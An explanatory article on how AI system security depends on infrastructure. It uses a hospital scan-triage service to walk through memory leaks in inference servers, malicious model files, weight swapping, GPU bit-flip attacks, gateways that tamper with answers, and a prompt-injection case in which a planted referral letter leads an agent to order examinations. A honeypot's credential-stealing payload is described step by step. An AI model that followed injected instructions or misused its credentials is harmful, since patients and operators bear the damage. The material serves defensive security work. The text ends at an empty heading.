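# How far AI system security depends on the security of its surrounding infrastructure

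## What is the infrastructure around an AI system?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is a model together with the computers, software and services through which people use it. Its infrastructure is everything it needs to run apart from the model. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted until they turn inputs into useful outputs. A program has to load this file onto a chip, feed it an input and pass the output on. That program needs a machine, a billing account for the machine, libraries written by outside authors, data storage and a network.

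An attacker who controls the infrastructure can often read, alter or stop the system without finding any weakness in the model. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, a survey from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Smith and Ingram (2025) treat the AI as one component of a larger system that includes sensors, storage and other software. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) similarly write in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference work on attacks against machine learning from the US standards institute NIST, that the impact of an attack may depend on weaknesses in the infrastructure as well as in the model.

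### A hospital that ranks scans by urgency

Suppose a hospital takes more head CT scans than its radiologists can read at once. Without AI, they read the scans in order of arrival. The hospital subscribes to a software vendor's service, which uses a model to look for bleeding in the brain, and any scan the model flags moves to the front of the queue. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) describes this as a "priority" protocol. A radiologist still reads every scan, so the model changes only the order.

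The order can matter a great deal. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a review, describes one deployment in which the median time to detect a brain bleed fell from 512 minutes to 19. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* summarises Momin and colleagues' review of 38 studies, which found a mean saving of only 4.3 minutes in turnaround time for the same condition. Their review also found that tools which reorder the list cut turnaround by 43.7%, against 7.6% for tools that only show a notification. Reordering therefore provides most of the benefit, and would also cause most of the harm if somebody tampered with it.

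A scan takes the following route:

1. The scanner sends the image to the hospital's picture archiving and communication system (PACS), the archive from which radiologists read.
2. A small routing program in the hospital copies the image and sends it over an encrypted connection to the vendor, along with a key that identifies the hospital.
3. The vendor's software checks the key and hands the image to the program that runs the model.
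4. The result goes back to the hospital as a file, and the radiologists' worklist changes its order.

Real systems work much like this. *MAIA* (2025), an account of a medical AI platform, describes the same round trip for scans of brain tumours, from archive to imaging server to model and back. Viz.ai, RapidAI and Aidoc sell cloud services for urgent findings, according to *Clinical AI in Radiology*, and many vendors build such services on general platforms such as Amazon Web Services. The example therefore involves three organisations, the hospital, the vendor and the cloud company. Under the EU AI Act, the vendor is the provider and the hospital is the deployer, and each has its own duties.

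### The layers, from the chip upwards

The chips are the lowest layer. Image models usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many multiplications in parallel, alongside an ordinary processor that handles the rest. Each device has firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls it before any operating system loads. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) lists unpatched firmware among the weak points of servers. Different chips also give very slightly different numerical results for the same calculation. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) shows that these differences are enough to hide in a model a behaviour that appears only on selected hardware. The scan service runs on a GPU in one of the cloud company's data centres, and the hospital's staff probably don't know which GPU it is.

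Hosts and containers are the next layer above the chips. A host is a machine with its operating system. In a cloud, it is usually a virtual machine, a slice of a physical server that software keeps separate from other customers' slices. The host runs a container, which packages the model with the code and libraries it needs, so whoever builds the container decides most of what runs inside it. Developers like containers because the same one can run behind a hospital's firewall or on a vendor's cloud servers.

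The vendor rents its hosts through a cloud account, which should be treated as a separate layer because it controls so much. An administrator who logs in can start and delete hosts, copy disks, replace containers and open the stored scans. A credential is a password, key or token that proves the right to do these things. Even a small service has many credentials. The vendor's engineers have logins, its programs have keys for fetching data from storage, and the hospital has a key it sends with each scan.

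An inference server is a program that loads the model and answers requests. Ollama and vLLM are two open-source examples for language models, and the MONAI Deploy toolkit helps developers package and run imaging models. Inference servers often handle requests from many customers at once. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies on the security of hosted language models, describes serving software that batches requests from different customers and reuses stored work between them. This lowers the price, but it also means one customer's requests can affect another's.

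A gateway stands in front of the inference server. It checks the caller's key, limits how many requests each caller may send, records usage for billing, and passes the request on. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from a Tencent security lab, explains that some gateways put many companies' models behind one address. Such a gateway usually holds the keys to all of them. The scan vendor's gateway has only one model behind it, but it receives images from every hospital that subscribes. Yang and colleagues describe much of this serving software as young, fast-changing and often used outside hardened production environments.

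Much of the code in the container comes from neither the vendor nor the cloud company. Frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow do the mathematics, and each depends on libraries by other authors. The vendor may also have started from a model downloaded from a public site such as Hugging Face. Smith and Ingram explain that a file in Python's Pickle format, which some models use, can run arbitrary code when a program opens it, so downloading such a model is more like installing software than copying data.

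Data stores hold what the system reads and writes. In the example, these are the hospital's image archive, the vendor's copies of the scans in cloud storage, the results, the logs, and the weights. Data stores often hold credentials too. Yang and colleagues mention experiment-tracking services as one place where data and credentials are stored together.

Outside suppliers are a layer in a looser sense, since they are involved in all the others. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) sorts the parties around AI infrastructure into developers, who create hardware, operating systems and platforms; integrators, who set them up; hosts, who make them available; and users, who run programs on them. One organisation can hold several of these roles. On the cloud side of the scan service, the cloud company is the host and the vendor is the user. The hospital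 is the vendor's customer and has none of these roles there.

The top level consists of the deployer's own systems. For the hospital, these include the PACS, the radiology information system that schedules examinations and tracks reports, the routing program, the worklist, the staff's accounts and workstations, and the internet connection. The model's output affects a patient only after passing through them. Some evidence suggests that security gets little attention at this level. Maimaitiaili, Jiamaliding and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Platform Architecture for Hospital Systems*, scored 29 studies of AI in hospitals from 0 to 5 on the maturity of five layers. Security and compliance came last with a mean of 1.69, while the application layer, which covers the use of AI in clinical work, came first with 3.17. A zero means that a study did not address the layer, so the low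 score partly reflects what researchers choose to write about and does not measure how secure the hospitals were.

### Who controls each layer

Cloud companies and their customers long ago agreed on a division of labour called shared responsibility. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) describes the usual version, in which the cloud company secures the infrastructure, hardware and virtualisation, and the customer secures its data, identities, configurations and applications. In the scan service, however, the cloud company's customer is the vendor. The hospital is the vendor's customer and may have no contract with the cloud company.

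| Layer | Who usually controls it | What the hospital can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and firmware | Chip makers and the cloud company | Nothing directly |
| Hosts and containers | The cloud company (physical machines) and the vendor (virtual machines, containers) | At most the region, by contract |
| Cloud account and credentials | The vendor | How it guards its own key to the service |
| Inference server and gateway | The vendor | Whether to go on sending scans |
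| Libraries and model files | Outside maintainers write them, the vendor picks them | Whether to ask for a list |
| Data stores | The hospital (its archive) and the vendor (copies in the cloud) | What it sends and, by contract, how long the vendor keeps it |
| Outside suppliers | The suppliers themselves | Which vendor to buy from |
| The hospital's own systems | The hospital, often with contractors | Nearly everything |

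The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, has tried to write down such a division for AI. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) starts from the principle that each component should have exactly one accountable party. It makes the cloud or platform company accountable for the computing infrastructure and marks the organisation that uses the system as "not involved". The assignment is reversed for identity and access management, where the using organisation is accountable. That seems right for the hospital's own staff and keys, but it is less helpful for the vendor's engineers, whose passwords open the cloud account and whom the hospital cannot supervise.

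Customers also have few technical ways to protect themselves from their providers. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 defences for hosted language models and found that customers or application developers could deploy 20 on their own. The other 30 needed the provider's cooperation, and they included every defence that relies on cryptography or special hardware.

The hospital could instead run the model itself. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a platform on which both the images and the model weights stay inside the hospital. The hospital then controls the hosts, the inference server and most of the stored data, but it also has to buy the GPUs and keep the software up to date. The chips and the libraries still come from outside suppliers.

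### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists usually divide what they protect into three properties. Confidentiality means secrets stay secret. Integrity means nobody alters data or behaviour without permission. Availability means the service works when people need it. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on machine learning along the same lines, but use the term "privacy" instead of the more common "confidentiality".

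In the scan service, confidentiality covers the patients' images, the vendor's weights and all the credentials. Availability means that results come back soon enough to change the order in which scans are read. If results stop, staff would probably notice within the hour, and a sensibly designed worklist would go back to order of arrival, as it was before the hospital bought the service.

A loss of integrity can be worse, because the service still appears to work. Suppose the first of ten scans in a queue shows a bleed. A radiologist reading the scans in order of arrival would see it first. If somebody has altered the AI's results so that three other scans are flagged and this one is not, it drops to fourth place, and the patient waits longer than they would have without the AI.

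### AI-specific attacks and infrastructure attacks

An AI-specific attack targets how a model learns or responds. The best-known kind is the misleading input. Smith and Ingram reproduce an early example in which a model correctly labels a photograph of a school bus, then labels it an ostrich after a faint layer of noise is added, although the two pictures look alike to a person. An attacker could do the same to the scan service by making tiny changes to a CT image so that the model misses a bleed. Other AI-specific attacks include poisoning training data, copying a model by collecting its answers, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will process.

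An infrastructure attack targets the ordinary computing systems around the model. For example, an attacker might steal the password of one of the vendor's engineers, log in to the cloud account and download every scan in storage. This requires no knowledge of machine learning, and the same attack would work against a payroll service. Vassilev and colleagues make the same distinction. They note that many AI systems are open to both kinds of attack, and they leave attacks on the underlying platforms to conventional security taxonomies.

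A single step is usually easy to classify as an attack on the infrastructure or on the AI system itself, but a whole attack can involve both. To change the pixels of a CT image, for example, an attacker would normally have to get into the hospital's archive or network first, which is an infrastructure attack. The NIST taxonomy has the same overlap. It includes control over source code, including third-party libraries, among attackers' capabilities, but an outsider would usually need an ordinary break-in or a compromised supplier to get that control. Classifying each step by the weakness it exploits is therefore more useful than classifying the whole attack by its result.

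### What it means to depend on a component

A property of an AI system depends on a component if compromising that component is enough to break the property while the model itself works as well as before.

"The model itself" here means the model as its developer built and tested it. If an intruder replaces the weights on the vendor's server with a worse set, the original model's test results still hold, but the service no longer runs that model. The integrity of the service therefore depends on the storage that holds the weights, and improving the model would not change that.

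Whether a system depends on a component also varies by security property. The company that carries the hospital's internet traffic can drop the scans, so availability depends on it. Because the connection is encrypted, the company should not be able to read or change the scans, so confidentiality and integrity appear not to depend on it. Such judgements need checking case by case. Zhou and colleagues cite an attack on commercial chatbots that sent their answers in small encrypted pieces. Researchers reconstructed 29% of the responses from the sizes of the pieces alone, which means that the chatbots' confidentiality did depend on the network.

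The word "enough" excludes components whose loss the system can absorb. Suppose the vendor runs the service in two clouds, and either can take over from the other. Availability then doesn't depend on either cloud alone, though it still depends on the mechanism that switches between them. Confidentiality is worse, because each cloud holds copies of the scans and a break-in at either exposes them.

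Security engineers call a component "trusted" if its failure would break the security policy, whether or not it deserves the trust. Depending on a component in this sense does not mean that attackers are likely to exploit it. All three properties of the scan service depend on the firmware of the machine that runs the model, but attackers may be far more likely to get in with a stolen password.

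## How does a break-in below the model become a failure of the AI system?

Encryption protects a scan on its way from the hospital to the vendor, but the inference server normally has to decrypt the scan before the model can process it. The model's weights are also unencrypted in the server's memory. Unless special hardware prevents it, whoever controls the server can usually read and change both the scan and the weights.

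The scan-sorting model takes only images, so the example also includes a language-model product from the same vendor, an assistant that drafts radiology reports. It consists of an open language model tuned by the vendor, a system prompt (standing instructions sent with every request) and a search function that retrieves passages from the hospital's guidelines. For difficult cases, a gateway forwards the request to a larger model at an outside provider.

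### Reading prompts, keys and weights

An inference server's memory contains much of what its users have recently typed. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), an advisory from a data-security company, describes how a stranger could read that memory in Ollama. A model file records the size of each of its blocks of numbers, and Ollama did not check that size against the data it received. If the recorded size was too large, the server read past the end of the data and copied neighbouring memory into a new model file, which the attacker could export. That memory could hold other users' conversations, system prompts and keys to outside services. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482*, the functions involved required no login in the standard distribution. On the vendor's server, such a leak could reveal patients' findings, however well the model wrote its reports.

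Logs can make a leak much larger, because a log may hold a year of requests while memory holds only recent ones. An intruder who finds the log needs only permission to read it.

A gateway is an especially good place to eavesdrop. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the customer's encrypted connection ends at the gateway, which opens a second connection to the model's provider. Between the two connections, every prompt and answer is in plain text. An attacker who copies the gateway's keys can also send requests directly to the provider at the vendor's expense. The login check can also let an attacker in. *What the Middleman Delivers* cites a flaw in the code that the open-source gateway LiteLLM used to verify callers' keys. The flaw allowed SQL injection, in which text from an outsider becomes part of a database command.

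Copying a model's weights from storage is simpler than copying the model through its answers. *Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) recounts Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to collect training data from its model Claude. An intruder with read access to the vendor's storage can get the model itself, rather than data for training another one, in the time it takes to download the weights.

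### From a file path to control of a machine

To change a system, an attacker usually needs more than a leak. Remote code execution, which lets an outsider run their own commands on a machine, is often enough. A flaw in LLaMA-Factory, a program for tuning language models, shows how a harmless-looking text field can lead to it. NVD's *CVE-2025-53002 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1576* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, together give the chain of causes:

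1. A user of the web interface enters the location of a checkpoint, a saved state of a model. The location can be a page on Hugging Face that belongs to a stranger.
2. The interface passes this location to the training program as the path of an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies a larger model.
3. In one kind of training, the program fetches a further file from the same place. The file should contain the weights of a layer that scores answers.
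4. The program opens the file without restricting it to weights. If the file contains code, the code runs.
5. The code now has whatever permissions the training program has on that machine.

The file can contain code because it uses the Pickle format. LLaMA-Factory opens it with PyTorch but did not turn on the PyTorch setting that accepts only weights. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53002* (2025) explains that this setting was off by default in PyTorch versions before 2.6, while LLaMA-Factory accepted any version from 2.0. Two installations of the same LLaMA-Factory release could therefore differ in safety because they used different versions of PyTorch.

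The flaw has a severity score of 8.3 out of 10, which assumes that the attacker already has some low-level access. An interface that only trusted staff can reach is therefore at less risk, although a staff member could still be tricked into entering a bad path. NVD lists version 0.9.4 as the fix, but in May 2026 GitLab's entry still listed no solution, so a vendor that relied only on GitLab's database might not have known about the update.

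If the vendor used LLaMA-Factory to tune the drafting assistant, the attacker's code would run on a machine that holds the training reports and probably a credential for the storage where finished models go. The attacker could copy the reports, swap the weights or delete both. If the weights were swapped, the hospital would receive the altered model in the next release, even though it never ran LLaMA-Factory itself.

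Updating LLaMA-Factory also does not fix other programs with the same mistake. In *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) found it again in ms-swift, another tuning program. Its interface inserts the path into a system command, which starts the program that opens the file. A scanner that follows only direct function calls would miss the connection.

### Changing what the system does

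An attacker with write access to storage can replace the model's weights or add an adapter. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* classes such attacks as persistent because the altered component stays in the deployed system until somebody replaces it. The altered model may behave normally except when a trigger chosen by the attacker appears. A model that reads scans, altered this way, could pass all of the vendor's tests and miss bleeds only in images from one make of scanner.

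Editing the system prompt takes much less skill because the prompt is ordinary text in a configuration file or database. One added sentence, such as an instruction to leave out small incidental findings, would affect every report the assistant drafts without changing the weights the vendor tested.

An attacker can also alter the documents the assistant retrieves. If someone raises the lung nodule size at which the hospital's guideline recommends a follow-up scan, the assistant's drafts will recommend fewer scans. A better model wouldn't help, and might do more harm by applying the false guideline more consistently.

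An attacker can also change the model's answer on its way to the customer, without touching the model or its inputs. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, point out that no model provider enforces a cryptographic check on what passes between the customer and the model, so the customer cannot tell if a gateway has altered the answer. Xie and colleagues add that a malicious gateway can alter answers only when particular keywords appear or after a certain number of requests, so an auditor who sends only a few test requests may see nothing wrong. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports a study in which 1 of 28 paid gateways and 8 of 400 free ones inserted malicious code into answers.

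The harm an altered answer does depends on what happens to it next. A radiologist may catch a wrong sentence in a draft. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* describes the harder case of programming assistants, whose answers can contain file edits and commands that the user's machine carries out.

### Flipping bits in GPU memory

An attack called Rowhammer can change data that the attacker has no permission to write to. Memory chips store bits as small electrical charges arranged in rows. Opening one row thousands of times in quick succession drains charge from nearby rows until some of their bits flip. An attacker who can run a program on a shared GPU may therefore be able to damage another customer's data by repeatedly reading their own data.

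The effect depends on which bit flips. Many models store each weight in 16 bits, with one bit for the sign s, five for an exponent e and ten for a fraction f. For ordinary values, the weight is

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1024)

The highest bit of the exponent is worth 16, so switching it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. Switching the lowest bit of the fraction changes the weight by less than 0.1%.

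In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first such attack on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation model that cloud companies also rent out. They searched four sections of its memory and found eight bits they could flip. They then timed the release of the memory around a weak bit so that a victim's model would load into it, and tried 50 positions for each model. The victims were five image classifiers with 1,000 categories. A single flip in the highest exponent bit cut their accuracy from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, the same as random guessing. Flips in the fraction had almost no effect.

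Language models can be just as fragile. *BitFlipScope* describes an attack that reduced a compressed version of Llama 3 8B from 67.3% accuracy to zero with three bit flips, and *TFL* reports that another attack, *SBFA*, severely damaged models from three families with a single flip. These results concern which bits would do the most damage. Flipping those bits on real hardware is a separate problem, because an attacker can flip only the chip's weak bits.

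*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more flexible attack on the GPU's page tables, which record where each program's data lies in memory. The attackers corrupted one of their own entries, which gave them read and write access to all of the GPU's memory. They copied a language model's weights from a running inference server, and in a separate test they recovered the private key in 44 of 1,000 cryptographic key exchanges. They also replaced one instruction in the copy of NVIDIA's mathematics library that was running on the GPU, and the same five classifiers again fell to about 0.1% accuracy. Their running time changed by less than 7%. This failure came from the infrastructure and not the model file, since the weights were intact and a checksum would have found nothing wrong. The attackers could also take over the whole host from the GPU, because NVIDIA's driver acted on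 some data from the GPU without checking it.

Both experiments assumed that error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits to detect and repair damage, was off. Lin and colleagues found two cloud companies that left it off by default on cards of this type, where it takes up about 6% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%. NVIDIA recommended turning it on. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then showed that ECC alone isn't enough. A better access pattern produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the A6000, compared with 16 for the original attack. ECC on these cards can repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two, but three can go undetected. At the higher rate, some blocks had two or three flips, and the researchers took control of the host with ECC on. OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium, passed on NVIDIA's revised guidance to combine ECC with a barrier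 that limits which parts of the host's memory the GPU can reach.

To carry out this attack, the attacker has to run their own program on the scan vendor's GPU. Lin and colleagues saw no bit flips on the cards they tested with high-bandwidth memory, the type in most large data-centre GPUs, or on newer cards with the same memory type as the A6000. A vendor that rents whole data-centre GPUs therefore probably has more urgent problems, but one that shares older workstation cards with strangers to save money has reason to check whether those cards are vulnerable.

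### When one service stops

The scan service works only while everything it needs is working. Consider five services: the hospital's internet connection, the vendor's login service, the gateway, the cloud storage and the inference server. If each is up 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, the chance that all five are up at a given moment is

0.999^5 ≈ 0.995

The system is down for about 44 of the 8,760 hours in a year, although each service on its own is down for only about 9.

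The assumption of independence makes little difference unless outages often coincide. If they never overlapped, the total would be 43.8 hours instead of 43.7. If every outage had a shared cause, such as a power failure, all five services would fail together and the total would drop to 8.8 hours. A backup reduces only the downtime caused by the service it duplicates. A second inference server that fails independently of the first would nearly eliminate downtime from inference, but the other four services would still cause about 35 hours a year.

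These figures describe accidents and are a poor guide to attacks, because an attacker can choose whichever of the five services is easiest to take down and keep it down. Dong and colleagues found that flaws that let callers exhaust a server's resources recur across several AI serving programs. Lee lists a version specific to language models, in which the attacker floods the service with requests that consume large amounts of text. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* uses flipped bits to make a language model generate text endlessly, which ties up the GPU for everybody else.

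An attacker can also use ECC to stop the service. When ECC detects an error it cannot repair, the A6000 ends every program on the GPU and needs a reset. Lin and colleagues caused about one such crash an hour. With a typical cloud repair time of 0.3 hours, they estimate 5.5 hours of downtime a day, whereas ordinary failures cause about 7 minutes a day (44 hours a year).

### From the model back to the infrastructure

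Attacks can also start at the model and end in the infrastructure. This can happen when the model is part of an agent, a program that acts on the model's output by running commands or calling other services. Suppose the hospital lets the drafting assistant file reports and order follow-up examinations, and gives it a credential for both. An attacker hides an instruction in a referral letter. The assistant retrieves the letter, and the language model receives the hidden instruction in the same stream of text as the genuine ones. If the model's output follows the attacker's instruction, the agent sends a request to the ordering system, which carries out the order because the credential is valid. No server has malfunctioned, and there may be no software flaw to patch.

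*The Dark Side of LLMs* tested attacks of this kind on 18 language models with six malicious prompts. The agents ran on a default Linux installation with an ordinary user's permissions, and the aim was to compromise the machine. In one version, the attacker only plants a document in the collection that the agent searches, and the user asks an innocent question. The experimenters put the whole malicious prompt in one passage to make retrieval more likely, so their tests are better evidence of what happens after an agent retrieves such a passage than of how often agents would retrieve one.

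The two directions can also form a loop, in which a break-in starts in the infrastructure, passes through what looks like the model's output and reaches another part of the infrastructure. Xie and colleagues note that a programming agent's commands carry the authority of the developer who runs it. An attacker who controls the gateway can therefore alter one command in the model's answer to run code on the developer's machine, which may hold credentials for many other systems.

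For this reason, neither the model nor its infrastructure can be secure alone. Fully patched servers will still accept a valid credential from an agent that is following an attacker's instructions. Even if a model resisted every prompt injection, a compromised gateway could still rewrite its answers. However, narrowing the agent's permissions limits the damage even if nobody can make the model resist injection. An assistant that can only read guidelines and save drafts cannot order examinations or delete the image archive, although it can still produce a wrong draft.

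Hospital staff would quickly notice if a service stopped or gave absurd results, but they would probably learn of stolen data only from someone else.

| Layer and attack | Property broken | What the hospital would notice |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory: flipped bits in the weights | Integrity | Flags that look random, probably within days |
| GPU memory: repeated crashes | Availability | Results that stop and return several times a day |
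| Training machine: code hidden in a model file | Any of the three | Nothing at first, perhaps odd behaviour after the next release |
| Cloud storage: copied scans or weights | Confidentiality | Nothing, unless the vendor reports it |
| Cloud storage: replaced weights | Integrity | Perhaps a change in how many scans the model flags |
| Inference server: leaked memory | Confidentiality | Nothing |
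| Gateway: copied prompts or keys | Confidentiality | Nothing, or an interruption if the thief uses up the vendor's quota |
| Gateway: altered answers | Integrity | Little, unless a radiologist compares the answers with the scans |
| System prompt or guidelines: edited text | Integrity | The same omission or wrong advice in many drafts |
| Any of the five services: an outage | Availability | No new results, and a worklist back in order of arrival |
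| Hospital's own systems: an agent misusing its credential | Any of the three | Unexpected orders or changes under a valid account |

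## How exposed and how flawed is AI infrastructure?

An attacker must be able to reach a component of the infrastructure and find a weakness in it. Six studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how exposed AI software is, how flawed it is, or both. They mostly cover public servers and open-source programs, which researchers can examine without asking permission.

### Reachable servers and open servers

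Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, counted publicly reachable servers that run language models or related tools. They used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to look for 15 programs by traits such as the title of the start page or the port the program usually listens on. By 20 April 2025 they had found 320,102 services. (The paper twice gives 320,012, but its counts for the 15 programs add up to 320,102.) Just over 40% of the services used plain HTTP, which has no encryption, so anyone who controls a network along the way can read or change the prompts and answers.

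A reachable server isn't necessarily open. Anyone can reach a hospital's patient portal, but it shows no records without a password. To find out which services were open, Hou and colleagues took a sample of up to 384 services for each program and sent them requests without logging in. The results differed enormously between programs:

| Program | What it does | Reachable services | Share of sample that answered without a login |
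|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Runs models and serves them to other programs | 155,423 | 80% |
| Open WebUI | Provides a chat page, often in front of Ollama | 37,242 | 0.5% |
| Jupyter Notebook | Runs code typed into a web page | 24,531 | 14% |
| ComfyUI | Builds image-generation workflows | 15,219 | 11% |
| Gradio | Builds web pages for trying out models | 9,729 | 16% |
| vLLM | Serves models to many users at once | 6,077 | 3% |

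Multiplying each program's open rate by its number of services gives roughly 133,000 open services, or 43% of the services for which the survey has a rate. About 125,000 of the open services run Ollama. Across all the other programs combined, about 5% of services are open.

Open servers also differ in what they let a stranger do. Of the sampled Ollama servers, 75% listed their models and 57% responded to requests to generate text, which would let a stranger use the owner's GPU for free. The address for deleting a model responded on 28% of the servers, but the researchers sent only harmless requests and did not test whether a deletion would work.

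The survey counts services, and a single machine or organisation can run many of them. In one case, 6,206 services shared a single domain name and two internet addresses. The total also includes Jupyter Notebook, which many people use for work unrelated to language models. Servers that only their owners can reach don't appear in the survey, so the 80% applies only to reachable Ollama servers.

### Software built for a trusted network

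Much of this exposure seems to arise because developers write AI software for a network where everyone is trusted, and other people then run it elsewhere. Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) explain in *InferD* how this happens with Ollama. Suppose an engineer at the scan vendor tries Ollama on a laptop. By default, it accepts connections only from programs on the same machine, so a password would add little. The engineer then moves it to a cloud host so that colleagues can use it, and follows the documentation by setting its listening address to 0.0.0.0, which makes it listen on every network the machine is connected to. Unless the cloud firewall blocks outsiders, anyone on the internet can now use the server, because Ollama still doesn't require a password.

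Ray, a system for spreading work across many machines, relies on the same assumption. According to its documentation, the control panel has no login by design, because a firewall is supposed to protect the whole cluster. The maintainers leave isolation to the operator, who may not know they are responsible for it. Hou and colleagues report that when AI programs do offer a login, it is often off by default or poorly documented.

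The gap between Ollama and Open WebUI supports this explanation. It more likely comes from the software than from differences in how careful the operators are, because people often install the two together. Part of the gap may also arise because some Open WebUI servers offer only the chat page and not the programming interface that the researchers tested.

Developers report similar problems. For *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) collected 2.2 million discussions from Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub and trained a classifier to find those about security. The classifier selected 312,868, and the researchers closely read a sample of 753. The most common deployment problems in the sample were insecure defaults and users' misconfigurations. In one discussion, a developer warned that ComfyUI users had exposed more than 1,000 servers by copying a start command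 that contained 0.0.0.0 without knowing what it did.

Across the whole sample, Nguyen and colleagues recorded 945 issues with systems and software, 339 with external tools and services, 164 with models and 77 with data. The first figure is somewhat inflated because it includes 325 incompatibilities between files, libraries and machines, which many security specialists would call ordinary bugs. Without them, 620 remain, still far more than for models and data together. However, the counts may understate problems with models and data because developers report what they notice, and a poisoned model may show nothing unusual for months, while a missing library produces an error message.

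Only 320 of the 312,868 discussions had a link to a CVE number, which identifies a flaw listed in the public catalogue. Many of the others probably don't describe a flaw that would qualify for one, and about 13% of the posts the researchers checked weren't about security. Even so, a vendor that watches only the catalogue will miss some problems that developers are discussing in public.

### What arrives at an exposed server

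To see who looks for exposed AI servers, Hammouchi and Lenzini built a decoy that imitates 14 AI services, including Ollama, vLLM and the gateway LiteLLM. It answers every request with a prepared reply and never runs anything a visitor sends. The decoy has no legitimate users, so every request comes from someone scanning, exploring or attacking.

The first requests arrived within hours. Over eight weeks between May and July 2026, the decoy recorded 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses. Most of this traffic was exploratory. A single request came from each of 71% of the addresses, and 64% of all requests were only for the start page or the list of models. Many of the addresses belonged to known scanning services.

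A further 601 requests, all from three addresses, carried a program for stealing cloud credentials. They were aimed at a LiteLLM feature that tests the connection to an outside tool. For one type of tool, LiteLLM does this by starting whatever program the request names, and these requests named Python and supplied the code for it to run. On a real server, the code would have done roughly the following:

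1. It searches the settings of every running process for about 80 kinds of credential, including keys for OpenAI, Amazon's cloud and the payment company Stripe.
2. It asks the cloud host for the temporary credentials that the host gives to its own programs.
3. It uses these to open the company's stores of passwords and keys.
4. It returns everything it has found inside LiteLLM's normal reply, disguised as the description of a tool.

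Because of the last step, a firewall that checks for suspicious outgoing connections would detect nothing unusual. The program was evidently still in development, since a second version appeared three days after the first and could also collect credentials from Microsoft's cloud and from Kubernetes, a system for managing containers.

A single decoy can't show how often attackers target a typical AI server. Hammouchi and Lenzini describe the eight weeks as a test of their equipment, not a measurement. The 601 requests came from three persistent senders, possibly all working for the same person, and a decoy at another address might have received none or thousands. Since the decoy ran nothing, it also can't show how many real servers the program has robbed.

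The absence of more advanced attacks is also weak evidence. Nobody used the credentials the researchers had planted, but the researchers had not spread them where thieves look. A skilled attacker could also recognise the decoy, because it replies within milliseconds and cannot answer questions that require reasoning. The safest conclusion is that at least one person is sending exposed LiteLLM servers credential-stealing code written for LiteLLM.

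### The same mistakes in different programs

Logins and firewalls limit who can reach a program but do not repair its code. Dong and colleagues collected 688 AI infrastructure projects from GitHub and 251 flaws that had become public since January 2024, all of them in 18 projects. For 232 of the flaws, the public record explained how to trigger them. Several kinds appeared again and again in different projects:

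- Callers could exhaust a server's resources (16 flaws in 4 projects).
- Callers could get around access controls (13 flaws in 4 projects).
- An attacker could make the server fetch an address of their choice, perhaps one on an internal network that trusts the server (11 flaws in 7 projects).
- Loading a model file could run code hidden inside it (9 flaws in 5 projects).

The LLaMA-Factory flaw is an example of the last pattern. These four patterns account for 49 of the 232 flaws, or about a fifth. Often, different teams had each written their own code for the same feature, such as loading an adapter from a web page, and had forgotten the same check.

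A published flaw is therefore a clue to where to look in similar programs. Dong and colleagues built a tool, InfraScope, that automates the search. It gives a language model a description of a known flaw, directs the model to the parts of another project that do the same job, and then tries to exploit any suspected flaws in an isolated copy of that project. Starting from eight known flaws, InfraScope searched 20 projects and reported 31 candidates, 24 of which were real. The general-purpose coding agent Claude Code found 25 real flaws but also raised 39 false alarms.

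InfraScope missed 45 real flaws that other tools in the comparison found, mainly because it looks for flaws closely related to a known one, while the other tools looked for any flaw of the same general type. The researchers also limited its search time on each project. When they let it run longer on a speech program with many missed flaws, it found the relevant ones at about three times the cost. The team found more than 20 zero-days in total, including those from a further test on the agent program OpenClaw. Maintainers had acknowledged 11 of them by the time of writing.

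These results show that the search is practical, and attackers can run it too. InfraScope used DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model from 2025, and today's models would probably find more. The results don't give a rate of flaws for AI software in general, because the researchers chose projects partly for their resemblance to other projects, which makes recurring flaws more likely. Also, a project with no published flaws may be one that nobody has examined.

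### Hosted apps and flagged models

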